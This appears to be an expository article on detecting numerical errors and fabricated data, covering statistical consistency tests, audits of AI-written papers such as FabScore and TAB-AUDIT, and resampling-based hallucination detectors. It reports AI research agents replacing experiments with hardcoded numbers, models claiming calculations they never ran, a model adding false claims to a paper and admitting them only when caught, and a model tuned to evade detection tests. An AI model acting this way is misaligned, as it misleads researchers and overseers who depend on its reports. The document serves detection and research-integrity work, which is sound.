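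The testers asked for the data behind the 21 articles with the more serious problems. For nine of them, they received the data or enough information to check the means, and all nine contained real reporting errors. Most of the causes were innocent. Several teams had reported the wrong number of participants, for example because they forgot that they had excluded some people or that some hadn't answered every question. One team's spreadsheet formula had selected the wrong cells, so the mean of one group became a data point in another. In one article, some of the apparent inconsistencies were the testers' own mistake, because they had mistaken an average of several questions for a single question. Two of the articles needed extensive corrections.

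These nine cases show that an impossible mean is poor evidence of fraud. They can't show how common fraud was among the 21, since researchers with something to hide would presumably be less willing to share their data. Brown and Heathers suggest checking the other statistics too. Suppose two groups of 44 people have means of 5.36 and 4.77, and the author mistypes the first as 5.63. The mistyped mean fails the GRIM test. The published t statistic, which measures the difference between the groups relative to the spread of the data, is still the correct 2.31, but the printed means imply 3.36. That mismatch points to a typing error. If the t statistic had matched the impossible mean, someone might have calculated it from an invented mean.

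An unstated group size can also cause a false alarm. The documentation for the GRIM function in scrutiny, a free software package, describes a study that reported means of 5.3 and 4.71 for two groups with 40 people in total. If each group had 20 people, a mean of 4.71 would be impossible. But both means are possible if the groups had 17 and 23 people, and the software found two other splits that work.

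Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, describe GRIMMER, an extension of the GRIM test that checks standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around the mean. It uses the fact that the squares of whole numbers are also whole numbers. Suppose ten people's whole-number ratings have a mean of 3.50 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1.20. The ratings add up to 35, and the sum of their squares is 9 × SD² + 35²/10. For any SD that rounds to 1.20, this sum lies between 135.35 and 135.57. No whole number falls in that range, so the mean and SD can't both be right, even though the mean passes the GRIM test.

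Another tool, SPRITE, searches for a set of individual answers that fits the published figures. Its results for a study from the Cornell Food and Brand Lab suggested that some children aged 3 to 5 must have eaten at least 46 carrots. Crone and Green report that these tools and other investigations led to 15 retractions of the lab's studies.

The GRIM test should work well on a language model that makes up means directly, because the model isn't averaging any ratings, so its means can be values that no set of ratings could produce. If it invents ten means for groups of 28, the chance that all of them pass is about 3 in a million. An agent that can run code could instead invent the individual ratings and compute the means from them, and every mean would then pass. Catching this requires forensic tests on the whole dataset. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), a study of AI-fabricated tables, notes that GRIM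 and related tools are powerful when their assumptions hold, but that they were not designed for papers written entirely by a model.

### Can models check their own arithmetic?

A model that can do a sum doesn't necessarily notice when the sum is wrong. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) on adding single-digit numbers, and all four always predicted the correct sum. The researchers then asked the models whether worked solutions were valid. When a solution contained one error, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", the models correctly judged both it and an error-free counterpart in 59% to 99% of cases. When the solution repeated the error, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", all four had great difficulty, and Qwen2.5-1.5B succeeded only 12% of the time.

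The researchers traced this to the order of processing inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers. In the middle layers, components that the researchers call consistency heads compared the digits of the two stated results. The correct sum became available only in later layers. When the researchers copied information from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B back into layer 1, the model's accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points. So these models were checking the text for consistency, which misses errors that agree with each other. The study is weak evidence about today's large models, which can write out the sum again before judging it.

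Language models have similar trouble with units. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models were accurate when the two quantities were far apart and much less accurate when they were close. A rough weighing of two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained their answers better than conversion to a common unit did. A model that compares quantities this way could detect a thousandfold error but would be unreliable on a difference of 10%.

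To measure how much the wording of a quantity matters, Atta-Duncan wrote 3,600 problems and restated many of them with equal quantities in another form, such as 1/2 for 0.5 or 200 cm for 2 m. Five open-weight systems solved 97% to 99.6% of the original problems, but got every version of a problem right only 85% to 98% of the time. Mistral Small 4 had the worst result, solving 70% of the problems with converted units. Of its 301 wrong answers there, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. Nearly all of them came from two of the four types of problem, including the one about boards. This was mainly a weakness of one model, since the other four answered at least 97% of the converted problems correctly.

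Atta-Duncan also tried using disagreement between versions as a warning. On a smaller set of problems, restating the quantities produced 122 disagreements, only one of which pointed to a real error, while ordinary paraphrases produced 15. The systems made almost no errors on this set, so there were few to catch.

A model can check its units by writing the check into its answer. In 2023, Toh and colleagues used GPT-4 to write programs that solved school math problems and recorded the unit of every quantity. If a problem gives the price per shirt, for example, the price has the unit dollars¹ × shirts⁻¹, and multiplying by shirts¹ leaves dollars¹. After each calculation, an "assert" statement stopped the program if the units didn't match. The researchers trained three 7-billion-parameter models on these programs, and all three did worse than the same models trained on ordinary programs. The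 best one, based on Mistral 7B, scored 68.2% instead of 70.4%, and the other two lost about 9 points.

The programs with units did worse partly because the models made mistakes in the checks. On 8% of the problems with several units, the Mistral model wrote a program that would have given the right answer if a faulty unit label or assert statement hadn't stopped it. The models also had fewer training examples with units (4,480) than without (6,877), and they were still improving as the number grew. But even with 1,000 examples of each kind, the programs with units did worse, at 56.0% against 63.8%.

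Newer models need less help with units. In *AI Buckingham* (2026), language models assigned physical dimensions to the variables in a problem, and a checker reviewed their answers against reference records. One round of revision raised the success rate by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 15 for GPT-4.1 mini and 2 for GPT-5 mini. But in a test about grains of sand, six trials failed because of problems with the checker's own corrections and citations, even though every initial assignment was correct.

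Finding a numerical error in a full paper is harder than checking a single sum, because the checker doesn't know where to look. In May 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* reported that the best model it tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the known errors in a set of papers, with a precision of 6.1%. Much stronger models have since replaced o3, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

### What to leave to ordinary code

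Once someone has settled what the numbers mean, ordinary code should do the arithmetic. It multiplies 60 by 7,000 correctly every time and uses almost no compute. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) notes that such checks, including tests of dimensions and financial arithmetic, can use little enough compute to run while a model is still writing, without calling another model.

Deciding what the numbers mean is harder to automate. The scrutiny software gives an example with six means from 40 people. It marks three of the means as impossible if the user leaves the number of questions at its default of one, but all six pass if the user enters the correct number, three. The software also requires the mean as text, because a number format would drop the final zero from 5.30, which is more precise than 5.3. A language model can read a paper's methods section and propose the group size, the number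 of questions and the units. The code can then run the test, and a person should check those inputs before accepting a warning.

The software in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses fixed rules even for much of the reading. It extracts each number and its unit from a summary and from the source, and converts equivalent forms to a single form, so "M" becomes "mol/L". It then matches quantities that describe the same thing and compares their dimensions, then their sizes. People wrote these rules once for all documents, which avoids the problem in VerityMath, where a model wrote new checks for every answer and sometimes got them wrong.

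Fixed rules leave many claims undecided. *Beyond fabrication* compared how well a rule-based checker and a language model could trace the numbers in AI-written papers to the experiments behind them. The rule-based checker confirmed only about a quarter of the claims, but human reviewers agreed with 78 of its 85 confirmations. The language model traced more of the sound claims, but it also accepted about three times as many numbers that came from the wrong experiment. Most of the claims the rules could not confirm were sound, so treating them all as false would have rejected more good numbers than bad ones.

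## Screening invented datasets and research results

To catch an agent that invents individual records and computes correct means from them, a checker has to examine the records themselves, or the code and logs that supposedly produced them.

### Why invented data leave traces

Each row of a real dataset describes one person or event, so the columns depend on one another. Tall patients tend to weigh more than short ones, and if a clinic closes at weekends, no visits fall on a Sunday. People and models that invent data often fill in each column separately, so every column can look realistic on its own while the connections between columns are missing.

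Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, had GPT-4o generate records for 6,166 surgical patients to create data that students and researchers could use without privacy problems. They compared the output with the records of 6,166 real patients at a hospital in Seoul.

The first prompt described the columns in words and gave no statistics. Half of the invented patients had diabetes, compared with 10% of the real ones. The class for patients not expected to survive without the operation contained 19% of the invented patients and none of the real ones. The invented ages ran from 18 to 89 and averaged 53.5, exactly halfway. Heights and weights also averaged close to the middle of their ranges, as if every value were equally likely.

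Height and weight seem to have been unrelated. The highest body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters) was 66.2, which, given the ranges in the dataset, requires almost the minimum height, 150 cm, and almost the maximum weight, 149 kg. The lowest, 11.4, requires a height of about 199 cm and a weight of 45 kg.

The second prompt included the average and spread of most of the real columns, and the new dataset matched the real one much better. Average height was within 0.1 cm of the real figure and average weight within 0.1 kg. But the average BMI, which GPT-4o calculated from each patient's height and weight, was 23.60 instead of 23.32, a statistically significant difference. Barr and colleagues didn't test the correlations between columns, but a missing correlation would explain the gap. If heights average 162.4 cm with a standard deviation of 8.4 cm,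 weights average 61.7 kg, and the two are independent, the average BMI is approximately

(61.7 / 1.624²) × (1 + 3 × (8.4 / 162.4)²) ≈ 23.6

The average BMI is lower in real patients because short people usually weigh less, so fewer of them have a very high BMI. The difference is only about 1%, and a checker who looked at height and weight separately would have found nothing wrong.

### Tests on a dataset

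| Test | Warning sign | What must be true for the test to work |
|---|---|---|
| Last digits | Some digits are much more common than others | The instrument measures finely and nobody rounds |
| Correlations | Measurements that should be related are not | The checker knows which ones should be related |
| Dates against weekdays | Routine visits fall on weekends | The clinic closes at weekends |
| Ages against birth dates | The age is wrong for the date of the visit | The age refers to that date |
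| Names against recorded sex | Many names do not match | First names indicate sex in that country |
| Missing values | There are none | Nobody has removed incomplete records |

Suppose a dataset contains 200 weights recorded to the nearest tenth of a kilogram. Each last digit should appear about 20 times. Suppose instead that 7 appears 40 times, seven of the other digits appear 18 times each, and the remaining two appear 17 times each. Adding up (observed − expected)² / expected over the ten digits gives 22.3. The last digits of real weights would be this uneven less than 1% of the time. The same result would be weak evidence of fabrication for blood pressures that a nurse reads off a dial, because people tend to round such readings.

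Dates are a stronger test when real visits would happen only on weekdays. A random date falls on a weekend two times in seven, so the chance that 20 random dates all avoid weekends is (5/7)²⁰, or about 0.1%. Recorded ages should almost always match the dates of birth and visit. A model that subtracts the birth year from the visit year and ignores the birthday will get the age wrong for about half of the patients if visits are spread over the year.

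Correlations require more judgment. In a dataset of 300 patients, two unrelated measurements will usually have a correlation between −0.11 and 0.11, so a correlation of 0.05 between height and weight would be strong evidence of fabrication. For many other pairs, the expected correlation is less obvious. In *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, Wjst examined an invented trial of two kinds of corneal transplant that other researchers had produced with ChatGPT. Wjst did not expect a high correlation between patients' vision before and after surgery, and was unsure whether some of the other measurements should be related. Other flaws were easier to judge. The trial had no missing values, surgery took place at weekends, names did not match the recorded sex, and suspiciously many patients were 17 years old.

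Even a dataset with no missing values can be genuine. The real data from Seoul would also fail that test, because Barr and colleagues had left out the columns with gaps.

Some tests compare the treatment groups in a randomized trial. Because chance decides who gets which treatment, the groups should differ slightly at the start, and being too similar is as suspicious as being too different. The Carlisle method is based on this idea. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that a check of 5,087 trials with this method flagged about 1.6% of those that had not been retracted. The check also singled out three researchers who had several retracted trials. Other software compares hospitals within the same trial, so it needs trials with more than one hospital.

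### When the generator knows the tests

Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, measured how well such tests detect data invented by a language model. In November 2024 they had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for three fictional trials of eye treatments. They ran 304 tests on the datasets, and 103 (33.9%) found signs of fabrication.

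Three problems appeared 12 times each, apparently once per dataset: names that did not match the recorded sex, first visits at weekends, and correlations below 0.1 between the study's variables. The researchers also counted nine cases of wrong ages, seven of repetitive last digits and six of suspiciously shaped distributions.

They then built a customized version of the model to account for what the tests check, and had it produce 12 new datasets. Only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) found anything, and four of the 12 datasets passed every test. Some of the others still had suspiciously shaped distributions.

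Genuine data might not have done much better. If each test wrongly flags genuine data 5% of the time, 304 tests will produce about 15 false alarms. Each dataset went through about 25 tests, so a genuine one would have a 0.95²⁵, or 28%, chance of passing them all. At that rate, three or four out of 12 genuine datasets would pass. This comparison is rough because the tests are not independent and some of them, such as the age test, should almost never flag genuine data. But it suggests that the tests had lost most of their power to separate invented data from real data.

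A failed test is therefore much more informative than a pass. The tests are useful against a model that invents data without trying to hide it, which is presumably the usual case when an agent fills a gap to finish a task. They are weak against anyone who knows how they work. Mo and colleagues expect detection and evasion to develop together, so any single layer of tests will become less effective over time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may avoid the simpler mistakes without help.

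### Judging a table without its data

Readers of a paper often have only its tables, so *TAB-AUDIT* (March 2026) looks for signs of invention in the tables themselves. It is based on the premise that a language model can easily imitate a results table's labels, such as method and benchmark names, but has more trouble imitating measured numbers.

The method uses a second language model, the observer, to measure how predictable each part of the table is. The observer reads one version with the numbers hidden and another that contains only the digits. For each version, the software calculates the perplexity:

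PPL = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

A token is a short piece of text, here often a single digit. A perplexity of 10 means that the observer was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The software subtracts the perplexity of the labels from that of the digits to get a difference d, and compresses it:

mismatch = sign(d) × log(1 + |d|)

For example, if the digits have a perplexity of 12 and the labels 8, d is 4 and the mismatch is log 5, or about 1.6. Invented tables tend to have a higher mismatch because they pair conventional labels with numbers that are unusual for that kind of table.

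The full detector also uses the table's shape and simple statistics of its numbers. Invented numbers were too tidy, with 42% of columns in GPT-4o's tables only rising or only falling from top to bottom, compared with 19% in tables by people. Real tables were more likely to contain three numbers in a row where one is the difference between the other two, as when a paper reports an old score, a new score and the gain.

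The researchers trained the detector on papers about language processing, some written by people and some invented by GPT-4o. They tested it on other papers of both kinds and on papers invented by the newer GPT-5.2. They set a threshold meant to flag 5% of human-written papers.

| | Papers invented by GPT-4o | Papers invented by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.987 | 0.883 |
| Share caught at the threshold | 93.3% | 21.8% |

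The AUROC fell only moderately, but the share of invented papers caught fell by more than three quarters. The second figure matters more to a journal, because it must avoid accusing many honest researchers.

The mismatch contributed less to the high score on GPT-4o than its prominence in the paper suggests. Its AUROC alone was between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the observer. Features of the table's shape, such as the number of rows and columns, reached 0.963 on their own. The detector had mostly learned what GPT-4o's tables look like, which can change with the next model or a different template.

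The experiment also can't show whether the detector picks up invented results or AI authorship, because every invented paper came from a model and every genuine one from people. The detector might flag a paper in which an AI agent reports a real experiment and miss a table that a person invented.

The researchers ran the detector on 1,469 papers from a leading conference on language processing, and it flagged 17. At a threshold that flags 5% of human papers, it should have flagged about 73 even if every paper was honest. The 17 flags are therefore no evidence of fabrication at the conference. The researchers describe the flags as a way to choose papers for manual review, not as evidence of misconduct.

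People do not find the task easy either. Three doctoral students in computer science judged 50 tables, half of them invented by a model, and scored an AUROC of 0.66. The study was very small, and the students saw each table without the paper around it.

### Comparing papers with their code

For papers that come with code, a checker can test whether the code produces the reported numbers. *FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a coding agent. The agent first lists every numerical result and figure in a paper as a separate claim. It then reads the code and any stored results, and runs the code if reading is not enough to judge a claim. It labels each claim as verified, unverifiable or fabricated.

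A paper can contain three kinds of fabrication. In data fabrication, the paper describes data other than what the code uses. In experiment fabrication, the code does not carry out the procedure the paper describes. In result fabrication, the reported number differs from the one the code produced.

Researchers applied FabScore to 6,978 claims in 144 AI-written papers. Three automated research systems wrote 90 of the papers. The other 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author. People could help with these submissions.

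| Source | Papers | Claims | Claims fabricated | Papers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 1,271 | 14% | 43% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 530 | 51% | 50% |
| Agents4Science (2025) | 54 | 3,825 | about 27% | 70% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 1,352 | 0.4% | 10% |
| All | 144 | 6,978 | 21.2% | |

Half of all claims were verified and 28.8% were unverifiable. Fabrication was most common in experiments, with 1,174 claims, compared with 206 for results and 99 for data. In 45% of the experiment cases, a simulation or a number written into the code replaced part of the experiment. Even among the papers the conference accepted, 59% contained a fabrication.

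Some of these claims result from ordinary programming errors. Wrong formulas account for 24% of the experiment fabrications, and other bugs account for 3.5%. A number from a faulty formula is false, but the model did not make it up. Excluding both groups would lower the overall rate from 21.2% to about 17%.

Six researchers checked FabScore's verdicts on 30 of the papers, with two people judging each flagged claim. They confirmed 142 of the 144 flags, a precision of 98.6%. (The full study also happened to cover 144 papers.) Chen and colleagues did not measure recall, the share of all fabrications that FabScore finds, because that would have required checking every claim by hand.

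Their comparison of two coding agents gives a hint of how many fabrications FabScore misses. The main version of FabScore used Claude Code. A version with OpenAI's Codex flagged 337 claims in the same 30 papers, and the reviewers confirmed 270 of them. If both versions divided the papers into claims in the same way, the papers contained at least 270 fabrications, and Claude Code found at most 142. Its recall was then at most 53%, and the true rate in the 144 papers is probably well above 21.2% by FabScore's own definition.

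FARS did much better than the other systems. Chen and colleagues suggest that its newer models and more elaborate design may be responsible. A simpler possible reason is that FARS makes much the same check before finishing a paper that FabScore makes afterwards. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *FARS* that the system compares the numbers in its drafts with stored results.

### How much a paper reveals by itself

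FabScore's results help to show how many fabrications a checker could find without the code. Chen and colleagues used a language model to sort the 206 result fabrications by cause:

- 85.9% conflicted with stored logs or other saved results.
- 10.2% conflicted with the results of running the code again.
- 2.9%, or six claims, were mathematically impossible.

One paper from FARS reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but the results file contained 2.2. An Agents4Science paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, with a margin of 4.5, but its code had generated the rate by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85 without measuring any successes. Neither figure looks impossible, so a plausibility bound would not have caught them.

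However, the 2.9% may understate what internal checks could catch, because the sorting model had to choose the single most fitting reason for each claim. An impossible number that also conflicted with a log could therefore have been placed in the first group.

If a claim fits several kinds of fabrication, FabScore gives data priority over experiment, and experiment priority over result. An impossible percentage that resulted from a wrong formula would therefore normally count as an experiment fabrication and be left out of the group of 206. Internal checks also look for contradictions between numbers that are each possible on their own.

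The Agents4Science papers offer a more direct measure, because AI reviewers had assessed them for the conference. FabScore found 1,027 fabrications in them, of which the reviewers had criticized 142 (13.8%).

| Kind of fabrication | Found by FabScore | Also criticized by AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 27 | 52% |
| Experiment | 883 | 10% |
| Result | 117 | 32% |

The 142 criticisms came from 49 reviews. In 63% of those reviews, the reviewer noticed a contradiction within the paper, and in only 4% a mismatch between the paper and its code. The 13.8% is therefore roughly what these reviewers caught by reading the text, and a more careful reader might have caught more. The figure also understates how useful reading is for screening, because the 1,027 fabrications were in only 38 papers, about 27 in each, and one good catch is enough to justify a closer look at the whole paper.

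In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) asked a language model to detect four kinds of flawed practice in automated research. One was running many experiments and reporting only those that turned out well, which need not leave any contradiction in the paper. The model did little better than chance when given only the paper, but significantly better on all four when also given the logs and code.

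Readers can catch more fabrications if they work out in advance how good a result could be. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of the honesty of AI research systems, includes a task in which wrong labels limit the accuracy a system can achieve. If 30% of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong at random, even a perfect classifier will match only about 70% of them. The benchmark counts an accuracy substantially above 70% as fabrication unless the system explains it.

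Another task, predicting which borrowers will default, has a reference AUROC of about 0.72 instead of a ceiling. This constraint is soft because a better method could beat it. An honest system that does can explain how, and the benchmark accepts such an explanation.

### What to ask for

It helps to ask for the code, logs and raw data along with the results. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Raw data also help in screening human work. Mo and colleagues describe an audit in which editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined individual patient data from 153 submitted trials and found false data in 44% of them.

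FabScore accepts a chart image as support for a figure only if it can find or regenerate the underlying data. If the code is missing, FabScore labels the claim unverifiable, because missing code does not prove that the result was invented.

The logs should come from the system that ran the code, because a model's own account may be false. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) searched several models' answers for claims to have run a calculation. Two experts compared the suspicious claims with the code that had actually run and its output, and confirmed ten cases in which the model had made up the run. The search looked only for certain wordings, so it doesn't show how often this happens. FARS reduces the risk by having separate software direct the experiments, check that the outputs are complete and keep a record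 of progress.

A number can match its log exactly and still come from an experiment that does not support the paper's conclusion. Volunteer reviewers with access to the code, logs and raw output of the FARS papers reported integrity problems in 39 of 140 papers (28%). FabScore had found fabricated numbers in 10% of its sample from the same system, but the reviewers were looking for more kinds of problem, including invented references, false claims of novelty and badly designed experiments.

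A model can also invent the text around correct numbers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a case from September 2026, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was helping to write the paper itself. The model presented accurate tables from the result files but added three unsupported claims about the study, including a false description of what one of the study's programs was for. The author noticed that parts of the model's account were inconsistent and checked the source files. The model admitted to the fabrications only after that check.

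## Asking the same question again, and errors that repeat

A checker who has a model's answer but not the data or code behind it can ask the question again and see whether the answer changes.

### Why guesses vary

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, give the example of a sentence that begins "Lionel Messi is a". Messi is famous enough that the model should put most of the probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions, and the model may write a different one each time.

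If a model gives one answer 95% of the time, the chance that ten samples all contain it is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. If the model gives that answer only half of the time, the chance is 0.1%. Ten matching answers are therefore good evidence that the model gives that answer most of the time, but weaker evidence that the answer is true, because a model can give a false answer just as consistently.

### Voting for an answer

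Resampling can also improve answers, a use that is easy to confuse with error detection. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), models wrote up to 40 solutions to each problem, and software took the most common final answer. With large models such as GPT-3 and PaLM-540B, this majority vote raised accuracy by 12 to 18 percentage points on some sets of math problems and by 7 to 11 points on others. The idea, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, is that many lines of correct reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones.

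If the mistakes lead to the same wrong answer, a majority vote can lower accuracy. Suppose a question has two possible answers. If a model is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three samples is right 64.8% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, the vote is right only 35.2% of the time. With more samples, the vote's accuracy approaches 100% in the first case and zero in the second.

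A vote also discards the margin of victory, which a checker needs. Ten samples that all agree and ten that split 4, 3 and 3 both produce a winner, but only the split is a warning. The terms can be confusing, because researchers often call the vote "self-consistency", while a "self-consistent error" is one that the model repeats every time, so voting can't correct it.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues used resampling to build a detector that checks each sentence of a longer answer. The detector uses temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable one.

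1. Ask the question at temperature 0 and split the answer into sentences.
2. Ask the same question 20 more times at temperature 1, so that the answers can vary.
3. For each sentence, ask a language model whether each of the 20 new answers supports it.
4. Count "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and average the 20 values.

If 14 of the new answers support a sentence, five don't and one reply is unclear, the sentence scores 5.5/20, or 0.275. Versions that need less computation replace the third step. One uses a small model trained to recognize contradictions, and the simplest looks for a word in the sentence that rarely appears in the new answers.

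The researchers tested the method on 238 biographical passages that GPT-3 had written. Human annotators read all 1,908 sentences and found that 73% contained something false. The researchers scored each detector by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly its average precision as it flags more sentences. Guessing would score 73 out of 100, the share of sentences that are false.

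| Detector | Score for finding false sentences |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 |
| Rare words | 85.6 |
| Small contradiction model | 92.5 |
| Asking a language model | 93.4 |

The researchers also compared each sentence with the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article instead of with the 20 samples. The best score barely changed, at 93.6. On the harder task of finding entirely false sentences in passages that were partly right, using Wikipedia raised the score from 53.2 to 65.3.

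These results are dated, since GPT-3 made far more mistakes in such passages than current models would. High scores like these can also be misleading. *SelfCheckAgent* (Muhammed, Rabby and Auer, 2025) applied similar checks to GPT-4o's answers to 998 problems from a mathematics competition. One version scored 94.9 for finding wrong answers, slightly above its score on the biographies. But 86% of GPT-4o's answers were at least partly wrong, so guessing would have scored about 86. The correlation between the detector's scores and the correct grades fell from 0.76 on the biographies to 0.31 on the math problems.

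### Semantic entropy

Two samples can differ in wording and still agree. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore measured how widely the samples spread over different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues developed this measure, semantic entropy, further in 2024. It takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, typically ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the capital of France.
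3. Work out the probability p of each group and calculate the entropy, SE = −Σ p ln p.

Kuhn and colleagues used the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers. These aren't available for many commercial models, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried using each group's share of the samples, which worked about as well.

Suppose someone asks a model when a bridge opened, and ten samples give 1931 six times, 1932 three times and 1935 once. The entropy is

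−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. An entropy of 0.90 nats equals that of a choice among about 2.5 equally likely answers (e^0.90 ≈ 2.5). If all ten samples give 1931, the entropy is −1 × ln 1, or 0.

| How ten answers split | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 6, 4 | 0.67 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
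| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.23 |
| Ten different answers | 2.30 |

A majority vote would treat the three rows that begin with 6 alike. The entropy separates them, but it gives only one score for the whole question. When the answers split 9 to 1, all ten get the same score of 0.33, although the lone answer is presumably much more likely to be wrong. A checker should therefore also look at which group the original answer belongs to. Scores from different numbers of samples aren't comparable, because the entropy of three answers can't exceed ln 3, or 1.10.

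Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT-30B, an open model that answered about half of a set of trivia questions correctly. Ten samples contained an average of 1.9 different meanings when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, and simply counting the meanings reached 0.79. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for entropy calculated from the exact wording.

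The grouping can wrongly separate answers that agree. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. Because the year alone doesn't imply the full date, the software put them in separate groups and raised a false alarm. For ages, prices and other numbers, a checker should decide in advance how precise an answer has to be.

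### Temperature, cost and long answers

Resampling at temperature 0 is useless because the answers would be almost identical whether they were right or wrong. A very high temperature makes even well-established answers vary. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if the answer is a single token and the model gives one option 90% and another 10%, a temperature of 2 changes those probabilities to 75% and 25%.

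| Temperature | Probability of the favorite | Chance that ten samples all give it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 88% |
| 1 | 90% | 35% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |

The same model's answers thus look consistent at a temperature of 0.5 and inconsistent at 2. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and found that sampling details made little difference. A warning threshold set at one temperature won't carry over to another.

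Generating the extra answers takes the most computation. Each new answer is compared with just one member of each existing group, so grouping ten answers takes nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ. A small model can make these comparisons with little computation. SelfCheckGPT needs more when it uses a large language model for the comparisons, since a passage of eight sentences and 20 samples requires 160 of them. A few samples provide most of the benefit. Cutting the samples from 20 to four reduced the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's scores and human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76.

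Long answers are also difficult to compare. If a model writes someone's biography twice, the first version may discuss their career and the second their family, but this difference isn't evidence that either is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues solved this by having a model split each biography into separate claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They put each question to the original model three times and calculated the entropy of the three answers together with the claim. On 150 claims that GPT-4 had made about 21 people, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true. The reconstructed questions ask for the same fact again, unlike follow-up questions, which probe its details.

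### How much more resampling can reveal

Researchers have proposed many other ways to score the agreement between samples. To estimate how much these scores could improve, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025; journal version 2026), in *Verify when Uncertain*, trained a neural network on the pattern of agreement among ten samples. Unlike the usual detectors, the network learned from examples with known correct answers, so its performance estimates the best that any such score could do. The best existing method came close to it in all six combinations of model and dataset. A better formula is therefore unlikely to help much, and further progress needs information beyond the agreement between answers.

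One possible source of evidence is the reasoning that many newer models write before they answer. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, asked a reasoning model where the multinational company founded by Robert Smith had its headquarters. Three of four answers were New York, which was wrong. The reasoning behind them named different companies, including Smith Barney, Procter & Gamble and one called "Smith & Nance", so the matching answers hid a series of guesses.

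Their detector, RACE, compares both the reasoning and the answers across samples, and checks whether the reasoning supports the answers. They tested it on seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, RACE had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.81. Semantic entropy reached only 0.52 to 0.56 on the six models where they could calculate it.

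The gap overstates how much the reasoning helped. SINdex, a variant of semantic entropy that also looks only at the final answers, scored 0.74 to 0.78 on the same questions, so most of the gap must come from how the older method processed the answers. Reading the reasoning added one to four percentage points to SINdex's result, though on one of the four datasets RACE did slightly worse than SINdex for QwQ-32B. A checker can also use the reasoning only when the developer shows it.

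On a single graphics chip, generating five extra answers in parallel with the original took 40% longer than generating the original alone, and RACE's analysis brought the total added time to 49%. Someone who pays a provider per token would save no money by running the samples in parallel, and might pay for six answers instead of one.

### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that resampling misses. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called the first answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and the other 15 all had the same meaning as it.

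They counted such errors in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

Suppose a small model makes 200 errors in 1,000 answers, and 50 of them are self-consistent. A larger model makes only 100 errors, but 50 are still self-consistent. The larger model is more reliable, but resampling can expose only 50% of its errors, compared with 75% of the small model's. All nine models are now old, and Tan and colleagues didn't test whether the trend continues in the much stronger models of 2026.

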